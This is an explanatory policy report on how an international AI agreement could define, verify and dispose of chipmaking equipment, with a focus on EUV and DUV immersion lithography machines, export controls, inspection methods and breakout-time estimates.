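# Verification and disposition of AI chip manufacturing equipment under arms-control agreements

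## How AI chips are made and how arms control is verified

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could restrict both AI chips and the machines that make them. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, usually packaged with very fast memory. These chips are made on thin disks of silicon in factories called fabs. Governments that chose to control a fab's machines would have to decide each machine's disposition, meaning what finally happens to it. They would also need verification, meaning ways for each party to check whether the others have kept to the terms.

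Chipmaking equipment has four possible dispositions. Under monitored use, the owner keeps running the machine while outsiders check what it produces. Conversion changes a machine or its factory so that it serves only permitted purposes, such as making chips for cars. Custody puts the machine under the control or seal of someone other than its user, by consent or by seizure. Destruction damages the machine beyond repair.

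The machines are of interest because they are few, large and expensive. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and equipment accounts for 70–80 percent of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Chips are much harder to track. An Nvidia H100 processor cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It, the advocates behind a 2025 book against building superhuman AI. They think it would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips, and that "fairly minimal monitoring" of a few key suppliers would prevent secret supply chains. They also call their proposals first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative.

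### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs the processors it sells for data centres but owns no fab. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan, and makes most of the world's advanced AI processors.

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disk of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are the largest suppliers. Inside the fab, the wafer goes through the same loop many times to build up layers. A deposition machine lays down a film of material, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto the photoresist, a developer washes part of it away, and an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it. One advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens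 of distinct machines, according to IAPS. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a figure of more than 1,000 steps for the whole chain from research to final use.

Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell most of the deposition and etching machines. KLA, also American, leads in the inspection equipment that looks for defects between steps. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. It is the only commercial supplier of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of 13.5 nanometres (nm) wavelength. It also leads in the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which passes 193 nm light through water, with the Japanese firm Nikon a distant second. DUV machines can also make advanced chips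 through multi-patterning, in which the fab builds one fine layer out of several coarser exposures or processing steps. Each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error. There is disagreement over whether an agreement should control only EUV machines or both kinds.

When the last layer is done, test machines touch each chip on the wafer with fine probes to find the ones that work. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States dominate the market for these machines. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips.

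The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made separately. HBM consists of memory chips that are thinned, stacked and connected vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it in their own fabs, using lithography, deposition and etching machines much like those in TSMC's. An agreement that counted machines only in the fabs that make processors would therefore miss the machines that make HBM.

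In packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a base with very fine wiring, then tests the finished part. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese (Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the biggest), fit the packages onto boards and build the boards into servers with power and cooling. The servers then go to data centres.

China is trying to build every part of this supply chain at home. Khan found in 2021 that 65 percent of its chip subsidies had gone to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials, so the new fabs would still depend on foreign machines. Five years later, much of that dependence remains. IAPS judges that Chinese equipment makers have matched foreign ones only in simpler applications such as packaging and testing, and that Chinese fabs still rely on stockpiled imports for lithography. It expects China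 to produce 1–2 percent as many AI chips as US companies in 2026. IAPS favours the export controls that it credits for this gap, but China's general dependence on imported lithography equipment is not seriously disputed.

### An EUV machine

If Anyone Builds It describes an EUV machine as about the size of a school bus and weighing 200 tons. According to IAPS, the most expensive model costs nearly $400 million, while other chipmaking machines start at $5–10 million.

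Most of the machine's bulk is needed to produce and direct extreme ultraviolet light. A generator fires about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. A powerful laser hits each droplet and turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb light of this wavelength, so the whole path has to stay under vacuum and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. Cymer, a Californian firm that ASML owns, develops the light source. Thousands of other suppliers contribute parts. According to IAPS, bringing the technology to market took ASML €6 billion and 17 years of research and development.

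A running EUV machine draws on the order of a megawatt. That is a lot for one piece of factory equipment but very little next to a large data centre, which *If Anyone Builds It* compares to a small city. A single hidden machine would be hard to detect from its power use alone, though the fab around it would draw much more.

ASML ships an EUV machine in pieces, in dozens of containers, and its engineers spend months assembling and calibrating it in a cleanroom whose floor has to be nearly free of vibration. The company then keeps staff near its customers' fabs to replace worn parts and keep the optics aligned. DUV machines need similar care. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months at Chinese fabs cut off from ASML's maintenance. The article gives no basis for the estimate, and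 Chinese engineers would have a strong incentive to keep yields up. Still, ASML knows where it installed each machine and has staff who visit it, and few makers of ordinary industrial goods have that kind of record.

### Rules, checks and responses

An arms-control agreement has three parts that are easy to confuse. The rule states what the parties may not do, such as operate an EUV machine to make AI chips. The check is how the other parties find out whether someone has broken the rule. The response is what they do about a violation, which might be to protest, cut off spare parts, impose sanctions, or leave the agreement. A rule can exist without a check, and a good check achieves little if nobody is willing to respond.

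*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, and calls for reliable warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. How early the warning must come depends on the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to gain the prohibited capability after deciding to break or leave the agreement. Inspections every few months are ample if breakout takes five years, but may come too late for any response if it takes ten weeks.

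Arms-control verification usually relies on declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections. Suppose a country has three fabs with forty EUV machines among them. It first submits a declaration, a formal list of the machines by serial number and location. Inspectors then make routine inspections, visiting the declared sites on agreed terms to check the machines against the list. These visits can reveal that a machine has gone missing from a declared fab, but not that the country has one it never listed. To find unlisted machines, the parties need challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request one. Governments are wary of granting this right because a rival could use it to look around a military base or a company's most secret production line.

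Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a machine's housing or power supply shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records who came near. Together with the inspectors' notes, these can provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where an item has been and what people did with it. If a camera fails or a seal tears, inspectors may have to count and identify everything again, although the gap in the record does not prove a violation.

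In portal monitoring, inspectors at the gate check everything that enters and leaves a site but see little of the inside. This appeals to fab owners, who guard their manufacturing methods closely. A crate large enough for part of an EUV machine would be hard to get past a monitored gate. Finished chips would be harder to detect because small sealed cartons look much alike, so inspectors would need the right to open cartons and test samples.

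Unlike all these tools, national technical means do not require access granted by the inspected country. The term ordinarily covers a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. Wasil and colleagues define the term more broadly as any method a government can use without the other side's approval, including whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence and data on energy use. They list ways to evade each method. For example, a country could put a facility underground and pump its heat into a lake, or avoid customs records by making its chips domestically. They conclude that no single method is foolproof, but that several together may detect what one alone would miss.

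Wasil and colleagues focus on forbidden data centres and training runs, so they treat fab inspections mainly as a way to count chips and check that their design follows the rules. They did not set out to explain how to verify that a machine has stayed sealed, or that a pile of scrap was once a working scanner.

Export controls have had mixed results in monitoring chipmaking equipment. IAPS reports that no EUV machine has reached China, but that Huawei used sprawling networks of affiliated companies to obtain DUV immersion machines it could not buy openly, and that US officials need permission from Chinese authorities to inspect sites in China. Monitoring a few suppliers has thus worked well for EUV machines, which never entered the country, but badly for finding out who uses the machines already there. This is evidence against relying on the "fairly minimal monitoring" that If Anyone Builds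 It envisions. An agreement signed by China could at least provide for inspections, which export controls imposed from outside cannot compel.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No agreement in force limits the chipmaking equipment that a country may own or operate, or lets others inspect it. The existing restrictions are export controls that supplier states impose on China without its consent. The United States persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China in 2019, and greatly widened its list of controlled equipment in October 2022. It also claims authority over machines built abroad with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands have similar controls. The closest thing to a treaty is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which some forty states, not including China, coordinate their export controls. IAPS sees little scope for new controls there because the arrangement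 works by consensus and Russia is a member.

Even allies disagree about the controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their restrictions on DUV machines with American ones or face unilateral US enforcement. It could also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach beyond US borders unacceptable. On 30 November, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another (dpa-AFX, *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*, 2026). Congress could still pass the restrictions in December as part of the annual defence bill.

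The United States and China are discussing AI, but not chip manufacturing equipment. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Over the next two days, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are closely matched except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The governments set the next exchange for November.

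That month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a few days after the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their contents or when negotiations would begin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule also has no stated response to violations so far.

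Specialists expect little more for now. Before the summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries can agree on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. His reason was that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and a government that hopes to take the lead has little reason to let inspectors into its fabs.

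## Which machines an agreement would cover

The parties would have to agree on which machines count as controlled equipment before any country could declare its own. A narrow definition would leave out machines that can make AI chips, while a wide one would cover thousands that mostly make chips for phones, cars and laptops and would give more governments and companies a reason to refuse. An inspector in a fab would also have to be able to tell whether a machine met the definition.

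Most proposals start with lithography, because it limits how finely a fab can draw a circuit.

### What a lithography machine can print

The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

"Feature" here means the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and a wider cone gives finer detail. The factor k1 stands for everything else, including the photoresist, the angle of the light and the design of the mask (the plate that carries the pattern). The physical lower limit on k1 is 0.25 for a single exposure, and fabs work somewhat above it.

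| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.25 | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 42.9 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 12.3 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 7.4 nm |

ASML's specifications fit the formula. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*, its best immersion machines resolve 38 nm or better, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. The water improves resolution considerably, because optics working in air cannot reach an aperture of 1. A dry 193 nm machine with an aperture of 0.93 would print features of about 55 nm at the same k1.

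"DUV" alone would be a poor term for a treaty because it covers machines of very different ages and capabilities. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the think tank CSIS, divides DUV machines into three families: immersion machines, which entered commercial use in the mid-2000s, dry machines that use the same light, and older machines that use krypton fluoride lasers. When the U.S., Dutch and Japanese governments reached their understanding in 2023, the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis complained that nobody had said how far back "DUV" went. Nikon's first DUV machine, from 1988, could resolve only 500 nm.

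### How older machines make advanced chips

"7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, or node, not the width of any part of the chip. The tightest wires in a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm. An immersion machine that prints 38 nm lines with 38 nm gaps produces a pattern that repeats every 76 nm, so the fab must use multi-patterning to roughly halve that spacing.

There are two common ways to do this. The fab can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it again and print the remaining lines. Or it can print coarse lines once, cover them with a thin film, etch the film away everywhere except on the lines' side walls, and then remove the original lines. This leaves two fine lines for each coarse one and reduces the spacing from 76 nm to 38 nm. A second round reduces it to 19 nm. The side-wall method adds few exposures but a lot of deposition and etching, so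 a definition limited to lithography leaves out the deposition and etching machines that do much of the patterning.

Printing lines in the gaps requires very good overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one exposure on top of another. ASML's NXT:1980i, the immersion machine that Chinese fabs have bought in the largest numbers, has an overlay of 2.5 nm between machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026). An error of that size is an eighth of the width of a 20 nm line. The newer NXT:2100i has an overlay of 1.3 nm.

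SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does with its EUV machines. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and in the dozen or so most critical layers an immersion machine has to make two to four exposures where an EUV machine would make one. Exposing twelve layers four times each would add 36 exposures to 80, an increase of only 45 percent, so the estimate is plausible only if cheaper dry machines handle many of the coarse layers.

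The cost and yield penalty grows at the next node, 5 nm. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's process there costs 40–50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. However, the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) puts China's most advanced production at 7 nm.

TSMC also used multi-patterning, though it was not under sanctions. It made its 7 nm chips with DUV machines (HotHardware, *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, 2026), and Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, was made with that process. This matters more for a treaty than for export controls, which keep EUV machines from one country. A treaty that shut down EUV machines everywhere would push TSMC, Samsung and Intel towards immersion DUV machines too, and they have better supporting equipment and more experience than SMIC.

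### Three possible definitions

The counts below are rough, because no public register of chipmaking machines exists.

| Definition | Approximate number of machines | Who holds them | AI chip production it leaves out | Ordinary chips it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV only | 300–400 | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, Micron; none confirmed in China | 7 nm AI chips made by multi-patterning; HBM made with DUV; packaging | Main processors of recent phones and computers; chips for automated driving |
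| EUV and DUV immersion | 1,000–2,000 or somewhat more | The same firms, plus SMIC, Chinese memory makers and many producers of ordinary chips | Etching and deposition; HBM stacking; packaging | The chips above, plus most memory, many other phone and laptop chips, and newer car chips |
| Whole advanced production lines, with HBM and packaging | Tens of thousands | Every maker of advanced processors or memory, plus packaging firms | Lines whose owners declare only older chips | Nearly all advanced phone, computer and car processors, and their memory |

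The EUV figure comes from adding up ASML's yearly sales, which totaled more than 300 machines by the end of 2025. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether an EUV machine might have reached China, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* (2026). ASML denied it, and the Commerce Department has not said whether it has any evidence. Without inspections in China, US officials had little except ASML's word to rely on, even for a machine this large.

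An EUV-only list would also affect many people who have nothing to do with AI data centres. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that EUV is used to make the chips in all of the most advanced smartphones and automated driving systems, as well as AI chips. The parties would have to choose between halting production of those products and letting the machines run under supervision.

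Immersion machines are several times more numerous. ASML sold 129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and both ASML and Nikon have sold them for about twenty years. The best public estimate for China comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants to ban all such sales. It counts 343 machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, about 270 of them NXT:1980i models. The count excludes foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's, and includes machines since retired or moved out of the country, according to World Journal's *中狂囤半導體製造設備浸潤式深紫外曝光機 美籲禁售*. Tom's Hardware considers the total plausible but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts and that it is unclear how many of the machines are running.

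China's purchases of immersion machines from ASML rose sharply after 2022. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, uses sales data obtained from ASML and four other equipment makers. It shows that China's share of ASML's immersion sales, counted in machines, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to Congress, describes a jump from 15–20 machines a year to 90. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China bought another 89 in 2025 and spent more than $13 billion over the two years. Purchases have since slowed. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's system sales by value in the second quarter of 2026, down from 41 percent in 2024, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its total sales for the year to come from China,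 according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). This may be partly because China's two main memory makers already have enough machines for three years of expansion, as IO+ reported.

The number of machines a country has is a poor guide to how many AI chips it makes. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft calculates that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough of everything else, could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors a year. At that rate, China's 270 machines would support more than 27 million. Actual production is far lower. The House committee cites a US government assessment that China made no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and one outside analysis that puts the figure for the 910C at 800,000. Most of China's immersion machines are presumably used to make other things, and the fabs that make AI chips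 are limited by a shortage of something other than lithography.

One likely shortage is memory. In the analysis that produced the figure of 800,000, projected output drops to about 300,000 in 2026 if China cannot make more HBM. This is the best argument for a definition that covers whole production lines, because limiting HBM equipment might hold back AI chips more than limiting immersion machines would, at least in China.

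Covering whole production lines would probably mean covering tens of thousands of machines. Judging by what fabs and machines cost, one fab holds roughly a thousand machines, and there are dozens of advanced fabs. Drafters would also need a threshold for "advanced". The United States uses logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. These thresholds include many chips that have no role in training AI models.

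A simpler rule, which McGuire supports and the House committee recommends, would control every machine that can process 300 mm wafers. All advanced production uses this size, and an inspector could check a machine's wafer size with a tape measure. But most fabs making chips at 90 nm or better also use 300 mm wafers, and the 90 nm node dates from 2004. McGuire counts this as an advantage because he also wants to slow China's production of older chips. An agreement about AI that used this rule would cover the machines that make a large part of the world's car and appliance chips, with no gain in safety.

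How much an EUV-only agreement would miss depends on its purpose. McGuire calculates from the two companies' published plans that Huawei's best AI chip will have 4 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's by the end of 2027. If an agreement is meant only to stop chips from getting ever faster, covering only EUV machines might be enough. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, argues that a country can make up for weak chips with large numbers of them if it has the electricity, and that China is building power plants quickly. Leaving out immersion machines would be a serious mistake in an agreement that limits total computing power, as most proposals to slow AI would have to.

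### Machine type, performance or owner

Export controls have tried three ways of deciding which sales to restrict, and American rules now mix them. Advanced machines (categories 3B001 and 3B002) need a licence for any buyer in China. Categories 3B993 and 3B994 cover equipment useful for both advanced and older chips, including less capable DUV machines, and whether it needs a licence depends on the buyer. According to CSIS, under the first version of the rules, in October 2022, SMIC's 28 nm fabs could buy a dual-purpose American machine that the government would refuse to its 14 nm fabs.

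Controls based on who owns the machines have worked worst. The House committee found that the share of Lam Research's Chinese revenue from companies on US restricted lists at the time of sale fell from 29 percent in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024. But the share from all companies on those lists by February 2025, including those added after the sale, rose from 39 to 59 percent. Lam appears to have sold less to listed companies and more to substitutes that the government had not yet listed. The committee does not allege that any of these sales broke the law. In most cases, the lists also did not bind foreign suppliers. The three American toolmakers' sales to listed companies fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled.

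Fedasiuk and Torres would control machines by technical performance instead. Regulators would set limits for wavelength, aperture and overlay, regardless of what the buyer claimed to be making. This improves on trusting the customer, but buyers and sellers can both work around a threshold. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and anything better. According to the House committee, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero by 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i, just below the threshold, nearly tripled. ASML also considered building a version of a DUV machine to satisfy the export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML May Release China-Specific Versions of Lithography Tools*. The Netherlands extended its licensing to the NXT:1980i in September 2024, but it can still approve individual sales. The EU's trade commissioner maintains that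 European controls have no loopholes, dpa-AFX reported.

A machine's performance can also change after it is sold. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese fabs are improving the overlay of older immersion machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market components. To verify overlay, an inspector would have to run test wafers through the machine, and the owner could make it perform badly during the test.

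The type of machine is much harder to disguise. Changing the software can't turn a dry lithography machine into an immersion one, and an EUV machine is unmistakable. Type is therefore the best basis for deciding which machines to declare. But the same immersion machine can make a car's display controller or an AI processor, so type is a poor basis for deciding which machines to shut down. The parties could declare every EUV and immersion machine and limit only certain uses of them.

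Many in the industry would object even to that. CNAS, which favours a full ban on immersion sales to China, concedes that the ban would cost ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron revenue and invite Chinese retaliation. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that wider restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. CNAS answers that China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and will continue either way. This dispute is about a ban that rivals impose on China, whereas a declaration that applied equally to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China would cost toolmakers little. Fab owners would, however, have to reveal how many machines they have, which they now treat as a commercial secret.

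### Parts, software and used machines

If an agreement lists only complete machines, buyers have an incentive to import components instead. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that a buyer could bring in components through several countries and assemble them at home, but they think this is so much harder than buying a whole machine that controls on components can wait. That is reasonable for a country starting with nothing, but less so for one that already owns hundreds of immersion machines and can use imported parts to maintain or improve them.

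Few companies make the most important parts. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively cease to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. Light sources for DUV machines are similarly specialised. Projection optics and light sources could go on the list with their own serial numbers, and inspectors could check deliveries against the machines that needed them. Pumps, valves and power supplies would be harder to track this way because thousands of ordinary factories use them. McGuire points out that existing controls on components have a large gap because allied governments do not restrict most sales of parts to Chinese toolmakers, and many machines can accept parts from several suppliers.

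Design software cannot go on such a list, because it can be copied without removing the original. US export rules do cover it. ESD Alliance (2026), the trade association of the companies that make it, describes category 3D993 for software that splits a pattern into several exposures and category 3D992 for software used to design packages that hold multiple chips. Since December 2024, the keys that unlock such programs have needed the same licences as the programs. Fedasiuk and Torres call the rule a speed bump, and report that Chinese engineers have kept writing their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. Under an agreement, suppliers could be asked to stop selling updates, but nobody could verify that a fab had deleted a program.

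An agreement would have to cover second-hand machines, or its list would be out of date within a year. A rule that covered only new sales would miss nearly all existing machines. Used NXT:1980-series machines are readily available, according to Tom's Hardware, and a fab that replaces its equipment has good reason to sell the old machines. Each machine should stay on the declaration under its serial number through every resale and any time in storage.

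### A machine bought for ordinary chips

The hardest case for any definition is a machine whose owner changes what it is used for. Suppose a Chinese company bought an NXT:1980i in 2024 for a fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars and routers, and two years later starts making 7 nm AI processors there. The lithography machine can stay the same, but the fab needs different masks, finer etching and deposition equipment, and engineers who can get the multi-patterning to work.

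Under an EUV-only agreement, both the purchase and the switch would be lawful. If the agreement covered whole advanced lines, the machine would become controlled when the fab crossed the threshold, and the owner would then have a reason to hide it. McGuire lists SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company publicly describes as 28 nm projects, and says evidence suggests work well below 28 nm. He does not describe the evidence. Without a right to inspect fabs that are not classed as advanced, other governments would have only suspicions of this kind.

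A list of all immersion machines handles the case better. It would include the machine from delivery and record which fab it was in, whatever its owner intended. Inspectors would already have the right to visit and could look for signs of a change, such as new etching equipment or many more exposures per wafer.

Even this list would fail if it named only ASML's models. Fedasiuk and Torres mention a machine designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm, and it appears to be Chinese-made. China plans to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The definition would have to cover any 193 nm scanner that prints through water, regardless of which company builds it.

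## How long it would take to rebuild chip production

Sealing an EUV machine, shipping it abroad or cutting it up would each stop it from making AI chips, but these dispositions differ in how soon a government that changed its mind could start making the chips again. That delay, called breakout time, is a useful way to compare dispositions.

The idea has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Writers on AI measure the equivalent period to different endpoints. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) counts the time until a country has developed dangerous AI capabilities or carried out certain AI activities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count the time until someone has built superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter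 than humans at every mental task. Both periods include making or finding chips, building a data centre and training a model. Controlling chipmaking equipment lengthens only the time needed to make chips.

How long rebuilding should take depends on how quickly other governments can detect it and respond. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay published before the September 2026 summit, recommends at least two to three years. Its author wants to be confident that the real time would be at least one year, and expects any estimate to be badly off because each advance in AI speeds up the next. The author admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

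Warning time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, because both countries have kept adding chips during the pause and the follower can do its secret research faster. These numbers are illustrative and assume that total computing power doubles every six months. That growth comes from newly made chips, so limiting production would slow the loss of warning time.

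### The case for controlling the machines

The argument for controlling equipment as well as chips has four premises:

- Chipmaking machines stay productive for longer than chips do.
- Without the machines, the supply of new AI chips stops.
- Nobody can replace the machines quickly.
- Other governments would see a rebuilding effort in time to respond.

Chipmaking machines last longer than AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so their draft treaty is stricter about sales of equipment than about sales of chips. EUV machines entered mass production around 2020. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that fabs would still be using machines from that time in 2030. That assumes ASML continues to maintain them. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales, according to *Message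 from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. Chips might stay in use longer under an agreement than they do now. Data centres often replace working chips because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. If no newer chips were coming, owners would have good reason to run the old ones until they failed.

Removing all lithography machines would stop the supply of new chips, but fabs could still fall back on 7 nm chips if they lost only their EUV machines. Patel thinks they might do so if demand for computing power were high enough, but he expects the chips to be much worse than a simple comparison of processing speeds suggests. Less fits on a 7 nm chip, so more data has to travel between chips, which is at least ten times slower than moving it within one. Better design could recover part of the loss. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times faster than its earlier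 Hopper chips, although both use the same manufacturing node. He thinks some, but not all, of these improvements would work at 7 nm.

Replacing all the world's EUV machines would take ASML about four years at its current capacity of about 70 a year. That capacity might rise to slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. Patel estimates that fabs have 250 to 300 of the machines, somewhat fewer than ASML's sales figures suggest. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* reported in 2025 that customers had already reserved the best models for years ahead. Building a new fab takes two to three years, but that work can go on while ASML builds the machines.

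But a country trying to break out would need far fewer than 280 machines. Patel calculates that three and a half machines running for a year can make all the chips, including memory, for one gigawatt of data centres. ASML builds that many machines in less than three weeks. Machines are therefore hard to replace only for countries that ASML refuses to supply, and the Dutch government would have to be a party to any agreement that relied on that difficulty.

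A country without access to ASML's machines would have to develop its own. ASML had a working EUV machine in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to bring the technology into mass production. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, though not many. He is sure that it will be making DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by then, and guesses that it will make about 100 a year, a number he calls "a shot in the dark". If he is right, controls on immersion machines would lose much of their effect on China within a few years.

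The last premise is that others would notice the rebuilding in time. Scher and colleagues call developing the capability to produce chips "a lengthy and conspicuous process". That is fair for a country that rebuilds openly, but secret rebuilding is a separate problem. Governments also have to act on what they see. After leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

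The following times are rough inferences from how long it takes to process wafers, assemble machines and build fabs.

| Disposition | What a party would have to do first | Time until the first new AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Start making AI chips on machines that are already running | About three months for a wafer to pass through an advanced fab, plus packaging |
| Conversion | Restore the old process and replace any equipment that was removed | Several months, or years if the fab has lost its lithography machines |
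| Custody | Get the machines back, reassemble them and calibrate them | Several months if they are in the country; hard to predict if they are abroad |
| Destruction, with ASML willing to supply | Buy and install new machines | A year or more, and two to three years if the fab is gone too |
| Destruction, with no outside supplier | Develop lithography machines | Many years |

### What one EUV machine can make

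The output of a single machine shows how much would depend on a complete declaration. A die is the piece of silicon that a fab cuts from a wafer to make a processor. If a fab used one EUV machine only for AI processors, the yearly number of working dies would be:

working dies = wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ EUV layers × dies per wafer × yield

Patel gives 20 EUV layers for a 3 nm chip, a speed of roughly 75 wafers an hour, and an uptime (the share of the year in which the EUV machine is running) of about 90 percent. The number of layers matters because the wafer has to go back through the machine for each one.

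ASML's ratings are much higher than Patel's figure. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists at least 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D and at least 220 for the newer NXE:3800E. Most of the standard EUV machines ASML sold in 2025 were the newer model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Patel does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that fabs expose their finest layers to more light than the rating assumes, which takes longer.

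The largest pattern the machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. The yield of 60 percent is an assumption, since chipmakers keep their yields secret.

| | Patel's working speed | NXE:3600D rating | NXE:3800E rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 160 | 220 |
| Exposures a year at 90% uptime | 591,000 | 1.26 million | 1.73 million |
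| Finished wafers a year | 29,600 | 63,100 | 86,700 |
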